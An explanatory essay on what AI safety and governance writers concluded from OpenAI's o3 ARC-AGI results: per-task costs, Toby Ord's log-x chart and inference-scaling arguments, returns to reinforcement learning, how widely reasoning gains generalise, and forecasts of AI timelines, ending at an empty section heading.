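# What AI safety and governance writers concluded from o3 and inference scaling

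## What o3 scored, what it cost, and how to read the chart

o3 is a large language model that OpenAI announced on 20 December 2024. It was one of the first reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that people find easy, it scored far higher than earlier language models, and OpenAI got the highest of its scores by spending thousands of dollars' worth of computing on each puzzle. Writers on AI safety and governance have disagreed ever since about what this showed. Some took it as a general advance in machine reasoning. Others, above all Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, thought that much of the gain came from the extra spending, and that users would have to pay for it again at every use.

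### Training and inference

Developers train a language model in stages. In the first and usually largest stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict text. It guesses the next word in a passage, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right word slightly more likely next time. Later stages teach the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Reasoning models also go through a lot of reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems and the training program adjusts it according to how well the attempts score. RL teaches these models to write a long chain of thought, the working they produce before answering.

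All of that happens before anyone uses the model. Running the finished model on a task takes more computing power, called inference compute or, by some writers, test-time compute. Developers measure a model's output in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and charge by the token. Inference scaling means using more inference compute per task to get better results. A developer can let the model write a longer chain of thought, or run it many times on the same question and choose among the answers.

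Ord explained the difference between pre-training and inference scaling on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, by comparing a model with an employee. Pre-training is like sending someone through school, university and graduate study. Inference scaling is like giving that person 100 or 1,000 minutes to write a client's report instead of ten, with time to draft, criticise and rewrite. In psychologists' terms, he said, pre-training strengthens a model's "System 1", its quick intuition, and inference scaling strengthens its "System 2", its slow, deliberate thought. A developer pays for pre-training once and spreads the cost over all its users, although a bigger model also costs more to run. The developer pays the full cost of extra inference on every task. Ord reckoned that a developer who uses inference to get the benefit of a tenfold increase in pre-training must pay ten times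 as much for each use.

### The test and its price

The AI researcher François Chollet published the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The test-taker gets two tries, and only an exact answer counts. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, scored 5% on the original set, ARC-AGI-1. OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, o1, scored about 32%.

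ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, tested a preview of o3 on 100 unpublished tasks at two settings that OpenAI chose. The scores, attempts, tokens and times below come from its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), with token totals divided by 100 to give tokens per task.

| | Low-compute setting | High-compute setting |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Attempts per task | 6 | 1,024 |
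| Tokens per task | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Minutes per task | 1.3 | 13.8 |
| Cost per task, first estimate | about $20 | about $3,000 |
| Cost per task, spring 2025 | about $200 | about $30,000 (Ord's inference) |
| Cost per task, since December 2025 | $26 | $4,560 |

Each attempt used about 56,000 tokens at both settings, so the high setting added more attempts without making each one longer. Ord (2025) calculated that the model wrote about 43 million words per puzzle, close to the length of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, on problems that his ten-year-old could solve in about four minutes.

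The cost estimates conflict because OpenAI never priced the preview. ARC Prize counted the tokens and multiplied them by the price of another OpenAI model, and only that price has changed between estimates. The first estimate implies about $60 per million tokens. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, then OpenAI's most expensive model, which implies about $600 per million. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the foundation, defended the choice in BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*, saying that o1-pro used a comparable amount of inference compute. ARC Prize republished only the low setting's cost at that price, and on 2 April Ord inferred that the cost of the high setting must have risen tenfold too. On 10 December 2025 the foundation switched to the price of o3-pro, $80 per million, which it has used since. (One row, for the low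 setting on 400 public tasks, still implies $600 per million, so its figure of $167 a task isn't comparable with the others.) The current estimates are therefore close to the original ones, and the $30,000 figure that still circulates is based on a price ARC Prize has dropped.

ARC Prize paid people roughly $5 a task, and Ord used $3 as the human cost. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the benchmark, puts the cost at only 30 to 60 cents a task, based on one or two minutes of work at median wages.

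Two facts about the tested model make its scores harder to interpret. OpenAI had trained it on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training tasks, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much it helped. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* reports that OpenAI confirmed the o3 released to customers in April 2025 was a different model. The released model scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium, The Decoder reported.

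### Ord's reading of the chart

OpenAI and ARC Prize both charted their results with score on an ordinary vertical axis and cost on a logarithmic horizontal axis, where each equal step to the right multiplies the cost by the same factor. Ord named these log-x charts in his January 2025 essay *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, which the research group Forethought hosts. Readers are more used to logarithmic vertical axes, as in charts of Moore's law, where a straight line means that the quantity of interest is growing exponentially. On a log-x chart, a straight line means that cost grows exponentially as the score rises in equal steps.

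In symbols, a straight line there means

score = a + b × log₁₀(cost)

so that every further b points multiply the cost by ten. Vahdati and colleagues fitted this formula to the ARC-AGI systems with published costs and found b to be about 15 points. At that rate, climbing from 30% to 90% takes four tenfold steps, or 10,000 times the money. o3's own line was flatter: between its two settings it gained 11.8 points for about 172 times the compute, roughly 5 points per tenfold increase. Some flattening is inevitable near the top, since no system can score above 100%.

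The exponential cost reminded Ord of brute force, which means trying the simplest approach over and over. He compared OpenAI's o1 chart with a 2024 paper by Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, *Large Language Monkeys*, which ran ordinary language models up to thousands of times on the same problems and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. Those results also rose in nearly straight lines between about 20% and 80% on a chart with a logarithmic x-axis, as part of a longer S-shaped curve. A model that solves a problem on one attempt in ten has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If it solves the problem one time in a thousand, it needs about a thousand attempts for similar odds. If a benchmark has similar numbers of problems at each of these levels of difficulty, every tenfold increase in attempts solves about as many new problems as the one before, so the line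 climbs steadily even though the model has not improved.

So the shape of the line cannot show whether a system reasons well or just tries many times. Ord guessed that o1 did something better than brute force, because OpenAI had taken so long to develop it, but he noted that OpenAI had left the numbers off the cost axis, which gave outsiders little to check. There is another reason to doubt that repetition explains everything about o3. The *Monkeys* method needs some way to recognise a right answer among thousands of wrong ones, but the ARC-AGI rules allow only two submissions. ARC Prize also rejected the brute-force explanation, arguing that no amount of compute would have got such scores out of GPT-4. Chollet thought o3 could adapt to tasks it had never seen before.

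Ord also objected that nobody had published scores for o1 and o3 at the same cost, although most people took the chart to show that OpenAI had gone from 32% to 88% in three months. o3's low setting used more than ten times the inference compute of o1's low setting, and its high setting used more than a thousand times as much. When Ord drew lines through the points for each model, o3 seemed to lie somewhat above o1's trend, but he could not tell how large the gap was or how much of it came from the training on ARC tasks.

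Ord revised this in April. At the o1-pro price, o3's points moved right by a factor of ten and ended up barely above the o1 line, and he said he was less impressed. The return to a lower price in December 2025 undoes most of that shift, so his January reading, that o3 was a modest but uncertain improvement at equal cost, is the better one. In the same April thread, he was more impressed by the small model o3-mini, which used a thousandth of the compute and broke the trend.

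When the curve moves to the left, the same scores cost a constant fraction of what they did before. Ord regarded that as useful but unremarkable for a method whose costs grow exponentially. He thought real progress would be a steeper slope or a higher plateau. His example of a steeper slope comes from game-playing programs, which search through possible moves and replies. Alpha-beta pruning lets them skip branches that cannot affect the choice of move. At best, it halves the exponent in the amount of computation needed, so a program can look about twice as far ahead with the same computation. For a higher plateau, he imagined a benchmark on which older systems level off at 40% however much is spent, and a new one levels off at 80%. He also pointed to a chart from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, showing performance on machine-learning research tasks at different time budgets. Human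 performance rose much more steeply with time than the models' did.

Ord asked developers to publish scores at several overlapping costs and to include lines for brute force and human performance. This has partly happened. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* draws a line connecting each model's results at different reasoning levels, and these lines typically level off as thinking time grows. Noam Brown of OpenAI, quoted in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, likewise said that benchmarks should report what a model can achieve with a given amount of spending on inference, such as $1,000, and that few besides ARC-AGI do so.

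### The forecast and what happened

The January essay also forecasts when o3's high setting will cost no more than a person. It cost $3,000 against a person's $3, or a thousand times as much. According to two trends Ord took from the research institute Epoch AI, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year, and computing itself gets about 1.4 times cheaper each year. Together these cut the cost roughly fourfold a year. Dividing the logarithm of the gap by the logarithm of that yearly fall gives about five years to close it. The $30,000 estimate would have made the gap 10,000-fold.

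| Fall in cost per year | 1,000-fold gap | 10,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4x | 5.0 years | 6.6 years |
| 5x | 4.3 years | 5.7 years |
| 10x | 3.0 years | 4.0 years |

o3, on this view, was a glimpse of what ordinary money would buy in 2030. Ord was open about the weak points. The threefold figure was itself uncertain, it described training rather than inference, and nobody knew how much improvement remained to be found. His best guess was that a system would beat 88% at human-level cost in less than six years, though he thought it would take years.

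Willison's *GPT-5.2* (2025) reproduces ARC Prize's announcement of 11 December 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 90.5% at $11.64 a task, about 390 times cheaper than o3's high setting a year before. That was still two to four times the human price. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then scored 93.0% at $1.88 a task, according to Vahdati and colleagues, and appears to have been the first system above 88% for less than $3. It came out on 5 February 2026, the date of Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6 Takes Lead in Agentic Real-World Knowledge Tasks* (2026), about thirteen months after o3's result. It cost more than a person only by the survey's own figure of 30 to 60 cents.

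Ord's six years was correct as an upper limit but a poor guide to how quickly the price would fall. At 4x a year, o3's cost would have fallen about fivefold by February 2026, but the price of a score at that level fell more than two-thousandfold. In April 2025 Ord had remarked that people had told him the price would soon come down, and it had instead risen tenfold. That rise was an artefact of the o1-pro price, and those people turned out to be right.

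It is less clear how much of the fall reflects better technology. Vahdati and colleagues attribute the 390-fold drop mostly to fewer parallel attempts and see little gain in the efficiency of the reasoning. The starting price was inflated, because the last dozen percentage points at the flat end of o3's curve cost 172 times as much as everything before them. Any later model with a slightly higher curve would therefore look hundreds of times cheaper. But cutting the attempts does not explain the newer scores. o3 with six attempts reached 75.7% for $26, and GPT-5.2 Pro reached 90.5% for less than half of that, so models have improved enough that they no longer need a thousand attempts.

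Comparing prices at the lower score avoids the inflated starting price. A forum post, *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% for 49 cents a task in November 2025. o3 had cost $26 a task, so the price fell about fiftyfold in eleven months, still far faster than Ord assumed. The plateau has also risen, which was one of Ord's tests of progress. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) records a score of 97.5% in July 2026.

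Familiarity with the benchmark probably helped. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reported that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the standard ARC colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The paper took this as strong evidence that ARC data featured heavily in the model's training, but could not say how much this raised the scores. By then, four leading laboratories were publishing ARC-AGI results with their new models. OpenAI had also trained the o3 preview on ARC tasks, so familiarity affects both sides of the comparison by unknown amounts. A price fall on this one benchmark is therefore a poor measure of how fast AI is getting cheaper in general.

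### Falling prices for a fixed capability

Broader evidence gives lower estimates of how fast prices fall. In February 2026, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI published *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, a reply to Ord's later essays, which had argued that reliance on inference would burden AI with lasting costs per use. Denain agreed that new and harder tasks often need long and expensive runs. But he argued that Ord had looked at models that were the best available when they came out, and so had missed how the price of a given capability falls afterwards. He estimated that it falls very roughly 5 to 10x a year. If a job costs $50,000 when an AI can first do it, then at the fast end of that range it costs $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after.

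Costs fall for several reasons. Smaller models match older, larger ones, partly through distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a big one's reasoning. Engineers produce each token with less computation, new chips do more for the same money, and models learn to reason in fewer words. Denain's example is FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to get roughly 27% of them right. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million at a low reasoning setting. The token count fell almost ninefold, but each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold. A threefold drop in eight months is about 5x a year, the bottom of Denain's range.

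He cautioned that models below a certain size probably cannot be capable general agents, whatever their developers distil into them, and that this would slow the decline. He added that heavily distilled models also seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. If so, the price of a benchmark score falls faster than the price of useful work, and the 5 to 10x figure partly reflects that difference.

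Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, reached the same range using a large collection of benchmark prices, though some of their data came from Epoch AI, so the two estimates are not fully independent. They looked only at open models, whose weights anyone may download and run, to separate technical progress from price competition. After they also removed the effect of cheaper hardware, about 3x a year remained. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts the hardware effect at about 1.3x, which brings the total to about 4x, the rate Ord had assumed. It also warns that the estimate rests on few benchmarks, few models and a short period; on one set of science questions, the 90% confidence interval for the algorithmic part runs from 1.5x to 6.8x. Ord's rate was therefore a fair average for the technology, but he was wrong to apply it to a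 single benchmark, at a score o3 had reached by the most wasteful route available.

The same study also found that while the price of any given level of performance fell 5 to 10x a year, the cost of running the newest models rose 3 to 18x, because developers made them bigger and had them reason for longer. Gundlach and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to publish the cost of each benchmark result.

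## Whether the gains came from better or longer reasoning, and how widely they apply

A reasoning model can outscore an older model because it learned to reason better in training, or because it writes far more before it answers. Only the extra writing adds much to the cost of each use, so Ord's concern about lasting costs depends on how much of the gain would remain if both models wrote the same amount. A model might reason better at equal length but only in mathematics, so whether the gain extends to tasks unlike those it was trained on is a separate question.

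### Two readings of the same data

Measuring the gain at equal length requires a reasoning model and the ordinary model it was built from, and outsiders often have to guess which models form such a pair. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the October 2024 version) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Ord later used the same pair and data. Users can switch off 3.7's "extended thinking" or cap its length. All three assumed that 3.7 is 3.5 with reasoning training added. Anthropic had described 3.7 without extended thinking as an upgraded 3.5.

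Ho and Berg estimated how much more pre-training compute an ordinary model would have needed to match a reasoning model. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of a family of models, plotted against pre-training compute, then found the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score and divided it by the ordinary model's compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, o1's advantage over GPT-4o was equivalent to about 9x more compute. The estimates for Claude ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central value of about 10x, and those for OpenAI's models were broadly similar. The reasoning training itself had probably added less than 20% to the compute.

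One analysis split the gain by comparing Claude 3.7 with thinking on and off. It attributed 3.7's improvement over Claude 3.5 with thinking off to training, and the rest to longer thinking. The two shares were roughly equal. Because they multiply, an even split of a 10x gain means about 3.2x from each.

Ho and Berg acknowledged a flaw in this comparison. Even with thinking off, 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as 3.5, so part of the "training" share came from extra length. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025) corrects for this. Ord plotted 3.7's scores against the number of tokens it wrote, on a logarithmic axis, and the points fell close to a straight line. He then measured how far 3.5's score lay below that line at 3.5's token count. This gap is what 3.7 gains without writing more than 3.5. The rest of the improvement comes from writing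 more, up to 30 times as much on the MATH benchmark.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from greater length | Share from greater length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition problems) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Ho and Berg and Ord disagree mostly over how to count the extra tokens that 3.7 writes even with thinking off. On MATH, using 30 times the tokens added 28 points, or about 19 points per tenfold increase, so writing two or three times as much should add 6 to 9 points. With the 6 points gained at equal length, 3.7 with thinking off should beat 3.5 by 12 to 15 points, or 35 to 44% of the whole improvement. Ho and Berg's method attributes all of that to training, which gives a nearly even split, while Ord counts only the 6 points.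 The two analyses also use different units. Near the top or bottom of a benchmark, even a large multiple of compute adds few points, and Ord conceded that this inflates the 92% for Mock AIME. He also tried S-shaped curves there, and the gain at equal length was still much smaller than the rest.

Ord gives the better answer on the gain at equal length, though his evidence comes from one pair of models and three benchmarks in mathematics and science. Most of the gain from length also depended on training, since by Ord's own account the RL taught 3.7 to make productive use of chains of thought 30 times as long. His percentages are best read as the share of the improvement that users must keep paying for.

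### The returns to more reinforcement learning

The Claude comparison covers only the first step, from an ordinary model to a reasoning model. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord estimated the effect of further RL using charts that OpenAI published with o1 and o3. The o1 announcement had two charts of scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. One plotted the score against RL compute and the other against inference compute, each over a range of about 100x.

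The AIME score rose from about 20% to 80% with 100x more inference, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100x more RL, roughly half the gain. Going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would therefore take about 10,000x more RL, or four tenfold increases instead of two. Ord checked this figure against the o3 launch video, where the score on another version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases in RL, from early o1 to the finished o3.

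If RL needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute as inference does for the same gain, then 10x more RL compute helps only as much as √10, or about 3x, more inference. OpenAI's charts also fit this, since o3 had about ten times the RL compute of o1 and reached the same scores with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 needed about a third of o3's tokens on two benchmarks, but this is weak confirmation because Ord had no figure for GPT-5's RL compute and only noted that another tenfold increase would fit.

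Ord also compared RL with pre-training. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100x more pre-training compute, and earlier studies had estimated that matching the gain from a step of that size would take roughly 1,000x more inference compute. At Ord's exchange rate, matching it with RL would take 1,000,000x more RL compute.

Despite these poor returns, RL was a good use of compute at first because developers had been doing so little of it. If pre-training uses 1 unit of compute and RL uses r units, the total is 1 + r. The first two rows below use Ord's illustrative figures for o1 and o3.

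| RL compute relative to pre-training | Total training cost | Increase from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09x |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8x |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5x |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2x |

Going from o1 to o3 added about 9% to the cost of training and cut the tokens needed for each later use by two-thirds. Once RL costs as much as pre-training, the next tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total training cost by 5.5. In July 2025, a chart in the launch video for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, suggested that the company had already reached that point. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close behind. He expected perhaps one more jump beyond GPT-5 before cheap RL scaling ended, and warned that developers "may have lost the ability to effectively turn more compute into more intelligence". A month later, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*,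 he allowed for "another jump or two" and changed "may have lost" to "may be losing".

In his reply for Epoch AI, Denain objected to the 10,000x figure, pointing out that OpenAI had left the numbers off the horizontal axes and that the slopes are based on a handful of points. Ord had largely dealt with the missing numbers in his November version, which reproduces a later OpenAI chart with relative compute marked on the axis and confirms the 100x range. The shortage of points is a bigger problem, because small errors in a slope produce large errors in the multiple. A rise from 33% to 66%, taken literally, implies about 4,000x instead of 10,000x.

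Denain's more important objection was that a better training method can change the slope. He cited experiments in which one RL method gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as another. Those experiments were far smaller than the training runs for o1 or o3, but doubling the slope would make RL as productive as inference on Ord's charts. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on RL while it was a small part of the budget.

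Even so, Denain agreed with Ord that RL improves performance largely by letting models use longer outputs. He added that RL also lets models do some tasks they couldn't do before with any amount of inference compute. Those gains have no equivalent in inference compute, so Ord's figures apply only to tasks the weaker model could have done by thinking longer.

Models have also kept improving at a given reasoning length. In Denain's FrontierMath comparison, the newer model needed roughly a ninth as many tokens as o4-mini. At Ord's rate, a saving that large would take about 80x more RL, but RL probably wasn't the only cause, since o4-mini was a small model.

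### Whether the training carries over to other tasks

Chollet's case that o3's gains were general rested on his account, in ARC Prize's December 2024 report, of how language models work. He described ordinary models as stores of small programs learned from human writing. Given a prompt, such a model retrieves a suitable program and applies it, but it cannot combine programs into a new one for an unfamiliar task. This would explain why ARC-AGI-1 scores rose only from 0% to 5% between 2020 and 2024, even though models had grown enormously. He thought o3 built a new program for each puzzle by searching through many possible chains of thought, with another model judging which were promising.

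Chollet said this mechanism was speculative. He thought that because o3 wrote its programs in ordinary language, it could not run them to check that they worked, and that a model judging them might make mistakes on unfamiliar material. o3 also failed some puzzles that people find very easy. Chollet predicted that it might score under 30% on the next version of the test, ARC-AGI-2, even with high compute, while a smart person would score over 95%.

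Ord expected RL to produce narrower abilities than pre-training had. His argument, in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), starts from how much a model can learn from each token it produces in training. In pre-training, every token comes with a right answer. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of about 100,000 conveys at most some 16 bits of information, and perhaps 3 bits once the model can already guess most of the text. In RL on tasks with a pass-or-fail result, the model may write thousands of tokens before it learns whether it succeeded. If it succeeds with probability p, that result conveys

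H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. The maximum is 1 bit, when the model succeeds half the time, and at a 99% success rate it is only 0.08. For chains of thought of 10,000 tokens, the limit is therefore 0.0001 bits per token. Ord guessed that the longest tasks then in use took o3 about a million tokens, which brings the limit down to a millionth of a bit.

Ord connected this scarcity with a familiar weakness of RL. DeepMind's game-playing programs far surpassed people at Go and many Atari games, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. Pre-training, by contrast, had covered everything people write about, so a good score in one area suggested ability in others. Ord hypothesized that RL would bring deep skill in the areas developers chose and little elsewhere, and that benchmark gains would become weaker evidence of general ability.

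Ord acknowledged that the figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, that partial credit can raise them, and that much of the information in ordinary text is useless. I think a larger gap in the argument is that the amount of information a model learns doesn't determine how widely it applies. A habit such as checking one's work might take few bits to learn and help almost everywhere.

Ho and Berg compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on every benchmark in Epoch's collection that had scores for both. About 10% of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, and scores on most of the others rose by more than 5 percentage points. Reasoning barely helped with creative writing or with guessing where a photograph was taken, perhaps because developers find such tasks harder to score and had put less effort into them. There were exceptions, such as AidanBench,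 a test of open-ended answers on which o1 beat GPT-4.5, a model known for good writing and probably trained with more compute.

This counts against the narrowest version of Ord's hypothesis. It does not show that reasoning helps with 90% of real work, because, as Ho and Berg warned, benchmarks consist mostly of closed tasks with easily checked answers, and reasoning models do best on those. A few months later, ARC Prize (2025) similarly judged that AI could reliably automate a kind of task if the underlying model knew the subject well and the task gave feedback that a program could verify.

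### Later tests of generality

Results since then are better evidence of how widely the gains apply than of where they came from. The newer models differ from o3 in pre-training, RL, reasoning length and the software around them, so none of these results isolates the share of the gains due to inference scaling.

The first results supported the sceptics. The released o3 scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2, against 53% on ARC-AGI-1, although the two tests share a format. This suggests that its skill carried over poorly even to similar puzzles, though it was not a strict test of Chollet's forecast, which was about the more expensive preview.

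Newer models have closed that gap. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026. Familiarity with the test may explain part of this gain, as it may on ARC-AGI-1.

ARC-AGI-3, a newer test, consists of small games without instructions, in which the player must work out the goal and the rules. When Chollet (2026) introduced it in March, people could solve every game and the best AI systems scored below 1%. By September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard setup, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. With the adapter, it needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on that measure.

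The same tests suggest that more reasoning about each move can reduce the cost of a whole game, so better results don't always require more spending per use. Under the standard setup, raising Astra's reasoning effort from low to maximum lifted its score from 17.5% to 62.7% and cut the total cost from about $38,000 to $26,000. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none, and maximum effort again cost less.

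Scores still depend heavily on the setup. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not consider success at them proof of general intelligence.

Paid work is a harder test of breadth. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the benchmark was introduced in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025). *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave the two leading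 models, one of them GPT-6 Astra, an average of 65% against the standards they apply to people. When Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models, none met the standard for an employee.

AI has advanced much further on problems where a computer can check the answer. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, September 2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. That is about a century of work for a single agent, so the result took a huge amount of inference compute as well as a capable model.

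Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. GPT-6 Astra's results fit that description, with nearly 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter but about 21% on freelance projects. Yet the best score on those projects rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months, so AI is improving quickly at open-ended work too. This improvement need not contradict Ord. Denain noted that developers had put much of their effort since o3 into applying RL to new fields, and training on many kinds of work can make a model broad even if each kind teaches it little about the others.

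## What forecasters concluded about timelines

In AI safety, "timelines" are forecasts of when AI will reach some milestone. The milestone is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. o3 could shorten timelines by showing that AI was already more capable than forecasters had thought, or that it would improve faster from then on. The dispute over inference scaling was mostly about how fast AI would improve after o3, because developers cannot keep multiplying what they spend on each task.

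### The survey that o3 interrupted

The website AI Digest surveyed 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 about how AI would perform by the end of 2025. OpenAI announced o3 during the survey, so *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) could compare forecasts from before and after the announcement. The clearest difference was on FrontierMath, where the best score had been 2%. OpenAI reported about 25% for o3, which the organisers entered as 24% after allowing for its uncertain cost. That was already higher than the earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025. People who answered after the announcement gave much higher forecasts, and they were also generally more optimistic about RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks.

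The two groups were different people, and the organisers had added o3's score to the survey's notes, so the gap between their medians does not measure how far anyone changed their mind. The later group's median was more accurate. FrontierMath's top score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%, and Epoch AI's review of the survey puts the earlier median about 30 points below that and the later one about 10 points above it.

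The medians in this table combine both groups.

| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Result, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = expert's reference solution) | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
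| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |

The combined FrontierMath median looks almost perfect because the low and high forecasts balanced out. Epoch's reviewer also guessed too high, predicting in May 2025 that the score would clearly pass 50% that year, and later partly blamed the error on reading too much into o3.

SWE-bench Verified was the only one of the five benchmarks for which forecasts were too high. o3's 71.7% was its best result from five attempts, and the organisers refused to count it because programmers usually have no hidden answer key for choosing the best attempt. Some respondents extrapolated from it anyway, so their starting point may have been too high, though others used the older figure of 55%.

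Respondents' accuracy in forecasting benchmarks did not show whose AGI timelines were right. Half of the respondents expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. They predicted higher benchmark scores than the other half, but Epoch found no significant difference in accuracy. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, well below the actual $30.4 billion.

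Public forecasts of AGI itself moved much less after o3. Ryan Kidd recorded the changes in *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* in January 2025. On Metaculus, a forecasting site, the expected date of "strong AGI" moved about a year earlier, to mid-2031, but it had been moving between 2031 and 2033 since March 2023. On Manifold, a prediction market, the date moved from 2030 to 2029, but it had also been fluctuating. Kidd suggested that forecasters might already have allowed for inference scaling, since chain of thought was not a new technique.

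### How far reasoning models could scale

Company leaders sounded bolder. Wiblin (2026) recalls in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in January 2025 that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI was probably three to five years away.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, thought such leaders were probably too optimistic but had enough evidence to be taken seriously. Early in 2025 he argued that four drivers of progress could all continue for at least four more years: training bigger base models, using RL to teach them to reason, letting them think for longer, and building better software for multi-step tasks. RL seemed to have the most room to grow. The Chinese company DeepSeek had probably spent only about $1 million on RL computing for R1, a model comparable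 to o1, and the largest developers could afford $1 billion. Todd expected money, computing power and researchers to become harder to add around 2030. He thought that by then either AI would have reached AGI or progress would be about to slow considerably.

*How far can reasoning models scale?*, which Josh You published with Epoch AI in May 2025, suggests how soon developers might use up Todd's thousandfold increase in RL. Reasoning training grew tenfold from o1 to o3 in about four months. At that pace, its compute would grow 1,000x a year, while total compute for the largest training runs was growing about 4x, so the gap between them would shrink 250-fold a year. Josh You estimated R1's reasoning training at about 6 × 10²³ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and the largest training runs at more than 10²⁶, a gap of at least 170x. If the best reasoning models were near R1's level, the gap would close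 in about eleven months, and after that reasoning training could grow only as fast as total training compute.

Josh You's forecast started from a guess about RL compute. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra scored about as well as o1 on benchmarks with an RL stage that used less than 1% of its base model's pre-training compute, but Nvidia had first trained it on reasoning written by R1. He also warned that developers might run out of suitable problems to train on. But if better data and algorithms had produced most of the gains so far, progress could stay fast after compute growth slowed. His forecast is easier to reconcile with Todd's than their headline figures suggest, because it covered only one of the four drivers that Todd combined.

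Ord was more pessimistic. In October 2025 he concluded that timelines should be longer, based on his estimates of how poorly RL scales. In a later discussion of his essays, he said RL compute could still grow about tenfold before it matched pre-training, and perhaps tenfold again after that, so he expected only a bit of slowing in 2026 and an appreciable amount from 2027. By then, he thought scaling might matter about half as much to progress as it had before.

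### What an hour of an agent's work costs

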